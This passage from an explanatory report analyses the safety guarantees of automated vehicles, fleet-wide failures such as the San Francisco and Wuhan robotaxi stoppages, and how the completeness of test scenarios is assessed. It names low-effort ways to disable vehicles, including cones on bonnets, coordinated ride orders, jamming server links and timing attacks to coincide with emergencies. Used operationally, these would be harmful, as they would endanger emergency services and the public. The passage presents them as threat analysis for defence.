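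RSS turns these rules into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

*d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)*

Here *v₁* is the speed of the following car and *v₂* that of the lead car. The following car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b₁*. The lead car brakes at a rate of at most *b₂*. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the lead car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

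Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the following car accelerates by up to 2 metres per second squared in that time. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the lead car may brake at up to 8:

*d = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21²/(2 × 4) − 20²/(2 × 8)*

*d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres*

When the gap falls below this distance, the following car has half a second to respond and must then brake until it stops or the gap is large enough again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided the lead car keeps to the assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, that no collisions occur in the direction of travel.

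The car calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest one. It can therefore consider the other vehicles one at a time instead of every combination of their movements.

The engineering association IEEE has tried to standardise the assumptions behind such models. Its standard 2846 sets out the minimum assumptions that developers have to consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) raises the question of whether, for example, a car should expect a pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment, or only behaviour that experience makes foreseeable. IEEE guidance (2024) covers how to choose values for a particular scenario and update them as it develops.

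A written list of assumptions shows a security analyst what an attacker would have to do to make the guarantee fail. Attackers can read the list too, but keeping it secret would be a weak defence because anyone can drive near an automated car and watch how it reacts.

### What each assumption costs in road space

The following table changes one assumption at a time in the RSS example. To convert the distance into traffic, it supposes that every car is 4 metres long, travels at 20 metres per second and keeps exactly the minimum distance:

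*Cars per hour in one lane = 3,600 × 20/(d + 4)*

| Assumption | Following distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40.4 m | 1,620 |
| The lead car may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,040 |
| The lead car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 3,720 |
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | 1,190 |
| The following car doesn't accelerate while responding | 35.0 m | 1,850 |
| The following car brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 4,280 |

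Allowing for the car ahead to stop instantly adds 25 metres to every gap and reduces the lane's capacity by more than a third. The assumption has some basis, because a car that crashes into a stationary lorry stops almost instantly, though no brakes could stop it that fast. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because treating every car ahead as stationary "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". On a busy road, other drivers would also merge into a 65-metre gap, and the following car would have to drop back each time.

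The assumption about the following car's brakes matters even more. Assuming that it can brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4 shortens the required gap by almost 28 metres, but that rate is realistic only with good tyres on a dry road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values for these parameters, possibly varying with road conditions.

A driver can deliberately brake harder than the assumed limit. If the lead car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A following car that keeps the minimum distance and brakes at only 4 metres per second squared hits it at about 23 km/h, even though it has followed every rule.

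### A dilemma about how much to assume

The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. A worst-case guarantee covers the motions in its set and no others.
2. The set either contains every physically possible motion or leaves some out.
3. If it contains every possible motion, dense traffic leaves the planner no safe way forward.
4. If it leaves some out, a driver can choose one of them on purpose.
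5. Therefore, no planner can keep moving in dense traffic and also guarantee safety against every driver.

Robotics research supports the claim that dense traffic leaves no safe way forward. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

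*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect prediction of where each person will walk isn't enough to keep a robot from freezing. If people approach shoulder to shoulder and the robot treats their paths as fixed, it finds no gap. A human in the same position keeps walking because the others make room.

Trautman tested this idea in 488 robot runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that didn't expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. The cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operator, at densities of nearly one person per square metre. The experiment shows that ignoring cooperation can make a robot less safe as well as slower, though a small robot in a cafeteria is very different from a car in traffic.

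Traffic rules make freezing less likely for cars, as the Munich drives suggest, but only by removing motions from the set. Even then, *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes set-based methods as "overly conservative". Stopping doesn't prevent every collision either, since somebody can drive into a stationary car. Some researchers therefore aim only for passive safety, meaning that the automated car is at rest if a collision occurs.

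It is hard to dispute that a driver can choose an excluded motion, but how much this matters in practice depends on who would do it. Most people won't deliberately cause a crash that could injure them. An attacker who has hijacked someone else's car doesn't take that risk, so a threat model that includes hijacked vehicles can't rely on the other driver's fear of a crash.

### Blame, probability and game theory

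One reply is to accept the argument and offer a different guarantee. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* aims for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. RSS has a similar goal, which designers can achieve and verify. According to the RSS paper, there would be no accidents if every road user followed RSS.

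The promise helps with ordinary mistakes and with deciding who is liable. But an attacker isn't deterred by being at fault, and a pedestrian's injury is the same whoever is to blame. What counts as reasonable behaviour also depends on local custom. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally *social*", because it reflects what a particular society accepts. A threat model should therefore treat collisions that aren't the autonomous vehicle's fault as harm, even if a safety case doesn't count them against the manufacturer.

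Another response is to accept any path whose collision probability is below a limit. The car can then move through dense traffic, because very unlikely motions add little to that probability. However, Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that such a method can't prove that a manoeuvre is free of collisions. Like any average-case analysis, it also fails against an attacker who chooses a very unlikely motion every time.

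Low limits are difficult to verify as well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that society might demand a rate of no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They estimate that a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving to show statistically that its cars met this limit, and they would require it to start again after any change to the planning software. Thirty billion miles is 150 times the distance Waymo's cars had covered without a driver by August 2026.

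Game-theoretic planning addresses the cause of the freezing problem by modelling other drivers as people who respond to what E does. E can then edge forward on the assumption that they will make room. This works if they want to avoid a crash. If the planner instead models the other driver as an opponent who wants a crash, it has to prepare for the worst response, and the freezing problem returns.

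None of these replies refutes the argument, but a designer can limit the damage when an assumption fails. Koschi and Althoff suggest that once a car can no longer avoid a collision, it should try to make the collision less severe. Driving more slowly where there are many pedestrians would also reduce the severity, whatever the other driver intends.

Game theory also explains why a very cautious car is easy to exploit. If everyone knows that E always gives way, their best move is to go first. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) cites reports from 2016 that human drivers were "bullying" automated cars. One of Waymo's cars, for example, had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of its caution.

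### Caution as an attack surface

Wan and colleagues looked for ways harmless objects could make a car stop or give up a necessary manoeuvre. Their attacker can't tamper with the car's software or sensors, and can only place ordinary objects near the road, or drive or walk nearby. The researchers excluded blocking the lane, because that would give the car a good reason to stop. They defined conditions under which a planner should keep going, such as when all the objects are off the road, and built a program to search for cases where the planner stopped anyway.

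Tests of three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware found nine weaknesses. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. One was probably a programming error, and the other eight came from overly cautious safety margins or rules.

In one case, Autoware kept 1.2 metres away from any stationary object. With that margin on both sides, a car about 2 metres wide needs a gap of more than 4 metres, which is wider than an ordinary lane. In simulation, the car stopped for cardboard boxes that lay completely outside its lane and was still stopped half an hour later. In another case, Apollo treated bicycles parked beside a junction as traffic waiting its turn, and waited for them to go first.

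The researchers also drove a real car past a box and a bin in a car park and ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This result supports the simulation, but a person was driving the car, and the study didn't test any company's commercial software.

A programmer can correct a bug, but reducing the safety margin might cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, since a slow car needs less room, but they leave its design to future work. With such a margin, E could creep past a box at the crossing that it wouldn't pass at full speed.

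Later tests found that the same program can be too cautious in some situations and unsafe in others. In some tests in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo either drove on unsafely at junctions with traffic lights or failed to proceed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found programs that passed a difficult test and then failed an easier one. Making such a program more cautious in general would not necessarily make it safer. The 2025 paper also notes that researchers rarely test for needless caution. Causing false stops was the attack that worked on all three driving programs in the Carnegie Mellon study described earlier.

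When several automated cars meet, their caution can leave them all stuck, even without an attacker. Suppose E is going straight across the junction and A, coming the other way, wants to turn across its path. Each stops to let the other go first, and neither moves again. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such deadlocks in simulation. It draws an arrow from each stationary car to the car it seems to be waiting for, and reports a deadlock if the arrows form a closed loop. By adjusting the cars' routes and starting times, it produced about 188 deadlocks, compared with 59 for the best alternative method.

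One of the two driving systems tested lets cars communicate, so a radio link alone doesn't solve the problem. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, though they expected deadlocks to matter more where many automated vehicles operate. That ranking makes sense for a single car but is less convincing for a fleet that can block a junction.

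An attacker needs little equipment to disable a robotaxi. In 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel discovered that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet was enough (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, Fortune). The group called on residents to do this to empty cars during a "Week of Cone", shortly before California regulators were due to vote on expanding the services of Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. It objected to surveillance by the cars and argued that they blocked buses and emergency vehicles.

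Cruise said the protest had little effect on its fleet, but that obstructing its cars could cause congestion. Placing a cone takes almost no time and no special skill, knowledge or equipment, so its feasibility is high under the attack-potential method. If one stopped car counts as a moderate disruption, the risk is 3 out of 5 in the standard's example matrix. The company can't simply program its cars to ignore objects on the bonnet, because an object there might be a person or be covering a sensor.

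The cars also got in the way without any cones. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had recorded 66 incidents with robotaxis since May 2022, including some in which the cars blocked fire engines.

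## Failures that hit many vehicles at once

In a correlated failure, many vehicles fail together because they share a cause, such as a program, a server or a power cut. A tow truck can clear one stopped robotaxi out of a fire engine's way, but if a hundred stopped at once, few cities could find enough tow trucks within minutes.

Shared causes undermine any threat model that counts compromised vehicles one by one. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each of the company's four cars at the crossing. The chance of taking over all four is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million, if the attempts are independent, but 1 in 100 if one flaw opens all four cars. Even if only a tenth of successful attacks used a shared flaw, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000, and the shared flaw would account for nearly all the risk of losing all four.

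In the counting arguments described earlier, one such flaw makes *f*, the number of vehicles that may send false reports, equal to four. Adding cars from the same fleet doesn't help, because each one also raises *f* by one. E is also one of the four, so even a good rule for weighing reports is useless if the flaw is in the program that applies it.

An analyst can instead list what the cars depend on and count the causes:

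| What the cars share | Cars that could fail together |
|---|---|
| The company's driving software, servers or support staff | A, C, D and E |
| A detector that both owners bought from one supplier | All five |
| The mobile network | All five |
| Electricity for the traffic lights | All five |

The list also changes how useful A's and B's reports are. The company may trust A more because it owns A, but for the same reason A is more likely than B to be wrong whenever E is wrong.

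### How one stopped car stops the next

In a cascade, one failure causes another. Suppose a false alarm stops E in the middle of the junction. C and D stop behind it, B can't pull out of the side street, and A can't turn. All five cars are now stationary, although four are working properly. An analyst who counts compromised cars would find at most one.

*Machine Learning Security of Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Ellis, Belguith and Tryfonas, University of Bristol, 2024) argues that researchers should treat connected vehicles as one system. Cooperating cars share objectives, but research on the security of their learned models mostly considers a single vehicle. The paper describes attack scenarios in which interactions between vehicles lead to cascading failures. In an earlier poster, Ellis writes that system designers need to know what risk they add by using a learned model at a particular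 place.

Answering that question well requires a way to measure the result. Ellis and colleagues describe finding indicators and metrics of a system's resilience under attack as a key challenge, and propose using simulation to look for them. An attack on a detector has a success rate, but there is no agreed equivalent for an attack on a fleet. Candidates might include the total time cars block a lane, the delay to ambulances, and the time traffic takes to recover. The Bristol paper argues for this kind of research and doesn't report measurements, but three recent events suggest what researchers would need to measure.

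### Fifty taxi orders on a dead-end street

In July 2025, a software engineer named Riley Walz organised 50 people to order a Waymo at the same time from what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. He described this as the first "Waymo DDoS" (Bedigan, 2025, *Road to nowhere*, The Independent). A DDoS, or distributed denial of service, is an attack in which many machines overload a server with requests.

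Nobody got into the cars, which left after about 10 minutes, each charging a $5 no-show fee. Waymo eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the next morning. According to Walz, who carried out the prank, the three or four human drivers who came along drove around the robotaxis, and the company handled the event well. He compared the effect to the end of a big concert.

In a San Francisco prank, 50 people ordered Waymos to the same street. If they all paid the $5 fee, it cost them $250 in total. The Fortune article *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) presents the prank as a sign that robotaxis need stronger cybersecurity, relying mainly on a manager at QNX, which sells software to carmakers. But stronger cybersecurity would not have stopped it, because the participants used the service as designed and there was no intrusion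 to detect. Limiting how many cars Waymo sends to one street would have prevented it, though real concertgoers would then wait longer. Waymo's response also left people who lived nearby unable to order rides, which completed the denial of service.

### The blackout in San Francisco

The power cut of 20 December 2025 overloaded a different part of Waymo's service, the staff who answer queries from its cars about dark traffic lights. City officials quoted by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, for ABC7 News, said Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure almost certainly counts stoppages rather than cars, because Waymo had only a little over half that many cars in the whole Bay Area (more than 800, according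 to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*).

People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand, and first responders moved at least two of them. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

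The city also struggled to reach the company. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the mayor seems to have learned this only later. Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that the surge of requests from cars had delayed its answers not only to the cars but also to calls on its hotline for first responders, who could have helped to clear the streets.

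A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue builds up. In February 2026 about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo (2026), or one for every 43 cars. Suppose all 70 serve 800 cars in one city and each answer takes half a minute. They can give 140 answers a minute. Once all the agents are busy, the average time from one answer to a car's next is

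*800/140 = 5.7 minutes*

If a car gets help every 5.7 minutes and can drive for 4 minutes before it needs help again, it stands still for the other 1.7. If more signals go dark and it can drive for only 2 minutes, its standing time more than doubles, to 3.7 minutes. The half-minute used in this calculation is invented, and Waymo's agents were also looking after cars in other cities.

Accounts of the cause differ. Waymo describes a backlog, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Both a backlog and a lost connection may have contributed. The cause matters because extra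 staff would shorten a backlog but couldn't help a car with no signal.

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. Measuring a fleet's resilience requires that figure, among others.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. The service had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the failure may have affected only about a tenth of them.

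Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Wang reported for Jiemian News, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that one man's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after half an hour a recorded voice mentioned a "network issue". Videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars, though police reported no injuries.

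The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that a breakdown in communication with the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. His inference is reasonable, but a faulty update could also stop many cars at once. In July, ifeng.com (2026) stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost their link to the cloud.

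An official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April 2026 that the authorities would publish their conclusions, but they had not done so by early September. Baidu had not disclosed the cause either, according to the Chinese site FintecDaily (2026).

Regulators acted without publishing an explanation. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis in April and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. China also stopped issuing new licences, so no operator could add cars or expand to new cities. Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan. The review ended in late June and licensing gradually resumed in July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By August,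 people in some of Wuhan's outer districts could order Baidu's cars again.

The event may have a more lasting effect through new rules. A draft national standard from June requires a driving system to handle the situation with its on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, ifeng.com reported. The standard is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao (2026). A draft traffic law sent to China's legislature in August would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic offences their cars commit while driving themselves.

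### What an attacker could aim for

Neither the San Francisco nor the Wuhan stoppage was an attack. A substation fire set off the first, and police attributed the second to a system failure. In a threat analysis, they are evidence about impact. They show what happens when a support queue overflows or a group of cars stops in traffic, but not how hard it would be to cause either on purpose.

Still, they make some targets easier to recognise. An attacker could stop a fleet without controlling any car's steering. Jamming the link between the cars and their servers might be enough, if the cars stop when they lose it. Flooding the support centre with requests, or disabling something outside the company that every car depends on, could have a similar effect. The dead-end prank is better evidence of feasibility, because ordinary customers carried it out, but its impact was small.

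An attacker can also wait to stop vehicles until an emergency, when clear streets matter most. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct streets in an earthquake, flood or fire. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An analyst who treats stoppages and emergencies as independent would underestimate the risk of both happening together, because an earthquake can cause a stoppage and an attacker can wait for an emergency.

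### When stopping is not safe

Automated cars fall back on stopping because a stationary car seldom hurts anyone. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has spent four years asking for a minimum standard for such stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he proposes adding a "floor" to the minimal risk condition in SAE J3016, the industry's definition of levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must reach such a condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote advice, where a human driver wouldn't pause, arguably belongs in level 3.

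The risk from stopping depends on how many cars stop as well as where. Other drivers can usually go around one car stopped in its lane, but hundreds of stopped cars can delay ambulances across a city. Stopping can therefore be the wrong decision for a fleet even when it would be right for each car on its own.

Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the support staff treat each car as independent. He also speculates that the cars' software may have rejected advice from staff, or that poor sorting of requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

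A car that has lost its main sensors may be safest where it is, so a strict minimum standard that sent it looking for a parking space could lead to an injury. But most of Waymo's cars pulled over and parked during the blackout, according to CBS News, so a higher standard seems achievable when only the outside help has failed. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, also want developers, regulators and local officials to plan together for lost communications and for overwhelmed support and retrieval crews, problems that no single car's software can solve.

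### How many stalled cars would block Manhattan

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates what would happen if an attacker stopped many connected cars in a city at once. It leaves open how the attacker would do it. In the simulation, ordinary traffic drives for 100 seconds, then randomly chosen cars stop where they are, and the others try to get past.

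Traffic often stopped completely, even with few stalled cars. The reason is geometric. A road is blocked when there is a stalled car in every lane and the cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together for anyone to weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set the minimum gap *s* at 14 metres, measured from centre to centre. For a road of length *L* with *m* lanes and *n* stalled cars in each lane, the probability *P* of a blockage is

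*p = (s/L)(2 − s/L)*

*N = nᵐ*

*P = 1 − (1 − pᵐ⁻¹)ᴺ*

Here *p* is the probability that two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes are too close to pass between, and *N* is the number of ways to pick one stalled car from each lane. The formula gives these results for a road 1 kilometre long:

| Stalled cars per lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

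Doubling the number of stalled cars from three to six per lane roughly triples the risk on a two-lane road and multiplies it by about seven on a three-lane road. The formula closely matched the simulations and also matched recordings of real traffic in which the researchers marked random cars as stalled.

They then applied it to a street map of Manhattan, marking each street as open or blocked according to its probability of being blocked. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate pieces, and many places lost access to hospitals and fire stations. That number of stalled cars is about 10% of the cars that fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of the cars there in medium traffic. The four largest manufacturers each accounted for around 10% of the cars registered in New York State. If an attacker stopped all the cars from one of them at rush hour, the probability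 of breaking up the network would exceed 40%, and with two manufacturers it would exceed 95%.

These figures assume that the stalled cars are spread at random, that they all stop at once and that nobody moves them. The model also ignores blockages inside junctions, which the researchers calculated would affect only about one junction in all of Manhattan. Ignoring them is reasonable for cars that stop at random moments, but in San Francisco the robotaxis stopped at junctions because the signals there were dark. A smaller number of cars stopped at junctions could do more damage than the formula predicts. However, drivers and police can push stalled cars aside or use the pavement to get past.

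Robotaxi fleets are still too small to cause the citywide result. The network stayed more than 95% intact with up to about 2,500 stalled cars, roughly three times Waymo's Bay Area fleet at the time of the blackout. The citywide threat therefore comes mainly from mass-market cars with an internet connection, whether or not they drive themselves. Local effects can still be serious with well below the number of stalled cars needed for the citywide result. In one run, 2,500 stalled cars spread across Manhattan blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood south of Central Park. Far fewer can also cause ordinary congestion, which the formula leaves out.

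### Limiting how far a failure spreads

Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing a city's connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of the cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, the threat analysis mentioned earlier, also lists network segmentation as a countermeasure.

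The estimate assumes that a break-in stays inside one network. If all 20 networks run the same server software, an attacker can reuse the same flaw on the next one, probably with much less effort. The company would also pay for 20 sets of servers and keys. If it divided its support staff the same way, 70 agents would become groups of three or four, and a closed road in one district could overwhelm one group while the others had nothing to do. Pooled staff cope better with local peaks, but a citywide event can then delay help everywhere.

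Staged updates limit the damage from bad software. A company with 3,000 cars might install a new version on 30 of them, wait a few days, then update 300 and finally the rest. A fault that appears immediately would stop only 30 cars. However, staging also delays security fixes, and attackers can study a fix to find the flaw in cars that don't have it yet. Staging is weak against malicious code that waits for a set date, because the first 30 cars would behave normally until then.

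Running different driving programs in different cars would address the cause of the problem. If A and E used different detectors, one flaw would be less likely to blind both. But the company would have to develop and test two programs, and each would accumulate fewer miles of driving. Different networks would also make intermediate fusion less accurate. Two programs trained on the same data may still make the same mistakes.

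A local fallback lets each car cope without outside help, as China's draft standard requires. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. But with a local fallback, the car has to make a doubtful decision alone, which the confirmation request was meant to avoid. The cars also share the fallback software, so if E, C and D all look for the same free space at the kerb, two of them will still be in the road.

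Waymo can now also send an instruction to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars no longer need to ask at dark signals, Wang reported for ABC7 News. This should shorten the queue considerably. But the instruction changes how every car behaves at a junction, so it needs as much protection as a software update. A car could limit the danger by acting on the instruction only where its own cameras confirm that the signal is dark.

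Spare support capacity is the least technical remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters after the blackout that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In a report, the office of Senator Markey, who questioned seven American operators, argues that cars with nobody behind the wheel need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a safety driver. Companies would have to pay backup staff who are idle on most days, and those staff would need to be able to move stopped vehicles. Waymo's ordinary agents only give advice, and just one team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Even that team needs a working connection to the car, so if a city loses its mobile network, people on the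 street still have to be able to move the cars by hand.

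## Why the list of scenarios cannot be closed

Backup staff, staged updates and separate networks all guard against failures that somebody has already imagined. In the crossing example, the van has stood still from the start, and every rule for E takes this for granted. If the van's handbrake fails and it rolls into the junction, E faces a situation that none of the earlier calculations covers. An analyst can add a rolling van to the list, but can't show that nothing else is missing. The argument runs as follows:

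1. A worst-case guarantee covers every behaviour in the model and no others.
2. The guarantee makes the road safe only if every behaviour that really occurs is in the model.
3. A proof inside the model can't establish this, because it can refer only to what the model contains.
4. Therefore, no such proof is enough to show that the road is safe.

A proof about the crossing can refer to E's speed and the pedestrian's position because the model has variables for them. The model has no variable for the van's speed, so nobody can use it to ask what happens if the van rolls.

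*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar reason why nobody can fully define an operational design domain (ODD). Anything physically possible can happen on a road, so any division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts is wrong. Engineers still need such a division, because without one they could never finish the specification. Even on a motorway, where traffic is comparatively simple, they might overlook extreme weather or a cyclist who has no right to be there.

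Including every possible motion in the model would freeze E's planner in dense traffic and would still leave out hazards such as oil on the road, which lengthens E's braking distance.

The argument means that confidence in a model's completeness has to rest on evidence from outside the model, such as tests, traffic data and incidents. It applies to bridges as well as cars, so it isn't in itself a reason to keep automated vehicles off the road.

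### Three kinds of gap

| Gap | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|
| A known scenario of unknown likelihood | A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, but nobody knows how often this happens |
| A known type with an unlisted instance | The pedestrian crawls out after a dropped phone, which no test included |
| A type that no one conceived | No example is possible, because an analyst who wrote one down would have conceived it |

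A risk rating requires an estimate of how likely a scenario is, but a worst-case guarantee does not. A guarantee can also cover instances that nobody listed, provided its assumptions are ranges. For example, a vehicle that allows for any pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres per second needs no separate scenario for each way of walking, as long as its sensors detect the person. Neither a risk rating nor a guarantee helps with a type of scenario that no one has thought of.

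Examples of unconceived types can be given only in hindsight. Marko and colleagues mention side-channel attacks such as Spectre, in which an attacker infers secret data from how long a processor takes to carry out certain instructions. An analyst who had never thought that timing could leak data would have had no reason to list such an attack.

A complete list would also go out of date. Marko and colleagues point to the arrival of e-scooters and to pedestrians wearing face masks during a pandemic, which may require retraining a car's perception software. They expect automated vehicles themselves to change how other people behave on the road.

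### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise although nothing is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, usually shortened to SOTIF, appeared in its full form in 2022. It divides scenarios by whether the developer knows them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously. From the point of view of E's maker, the four classes might look like this:

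| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The van is parked and nobody is behind it | A pedestrian steps out when E is 12 metres away |
| Unknown | Somebody in a carnival costume waits on the pavement, and E passes safely | The same person steps out, and E's detector misses them |

The aim is to make the class of unknown, hazardous scenarios as small as possible. Testing can reveal an unknown scenario, and the developer can then change the design or restrict where the car drives. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the vehicle as well as the scene, so the costume may be harmless to B but dangerous to E.

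Finally, the developer must judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) report in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the standard suggests 16 methods for this but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios remain. Without such a measure, they argue, a manufacturer can't tell when a car is ready for release, and a legislator can't tell which set of tests should be enough.

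### What reviews found about completeness

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles, published before 2023, on ways to generate test scenarios. They sorted the methods into five groups:

| Method | How it produces scenarios | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Reconstructs or varies recorded traffic | Depends on what the recordings contain |
| Optimisation | Searches for the worst result | May settle on a case that is only the worst nearby |
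| Combinational | Combines elements systematically | Doesn't aim for hazardous cases |
| Expert-based | Applies human knowledge, such as traffic rules | Doesn't scale, and covers only what experts think of |
| Random | Picks values at random | Unsystematic |

None of the automated methods reviewed covered everything that probably matters on real roads. The reviewers couldn't check completeness directly because there are too many possible elements, but they could disprove it by finding one that was missing. They easily found several, including gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a broken bulb in a traffic light. On average, the methods covered temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites and closures, the least.

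The reviewers also found no objective line between known and unknown scenarios. Each manufacturer or testing organisation may have its own database, so a scenario that B's maker recorded years ago can be unknown to E's maker. The reviewers therefore had to choose a convention for their own analysis, and counted a scenario as known if it came from real observations, an existing database or an expert. A claim that few unknown scenarios remain depends partly on whose knowledge is included.

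*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), an earlier review of 86 papers, reached similar conclusions and called the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite". For example, suppose a tester describes the crossing with 20 factors, such as the light, the rain and the pedestrian's speed, and allows five values for each. Testing all 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations would take about 3,000 years at 1,000 simulations a second. The tester could cover every pair of values in fewer than 100 runs, but might miss a danger that arises only when three factors combine. Neither approach would reveal a relevant factor that the tester had left out.

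A smaller operational design domain (ODD) is easier to cover, and Birkemeyer and colleagues think it is possible to cover a limited one. However, Zhang and colleagues knew of no method for defining an ODD completely. They expect a car to tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users and class worse misbehaviour as an exit from the ODD. Because the boundary is vague, a company could describe the same accident as a weakness in its car or as an event outside the conditions it had promised the car would handle.

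A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, can at least include such doubts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend recording "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim may not hold, such as hazards that the case hasn't treated or tests that covered too little. A defeater for the crossing could be that nobody has analysed a moving van. Recording it shows a reviewer where to look, but doesn't help anyone find a defeater that nobody has thought of.

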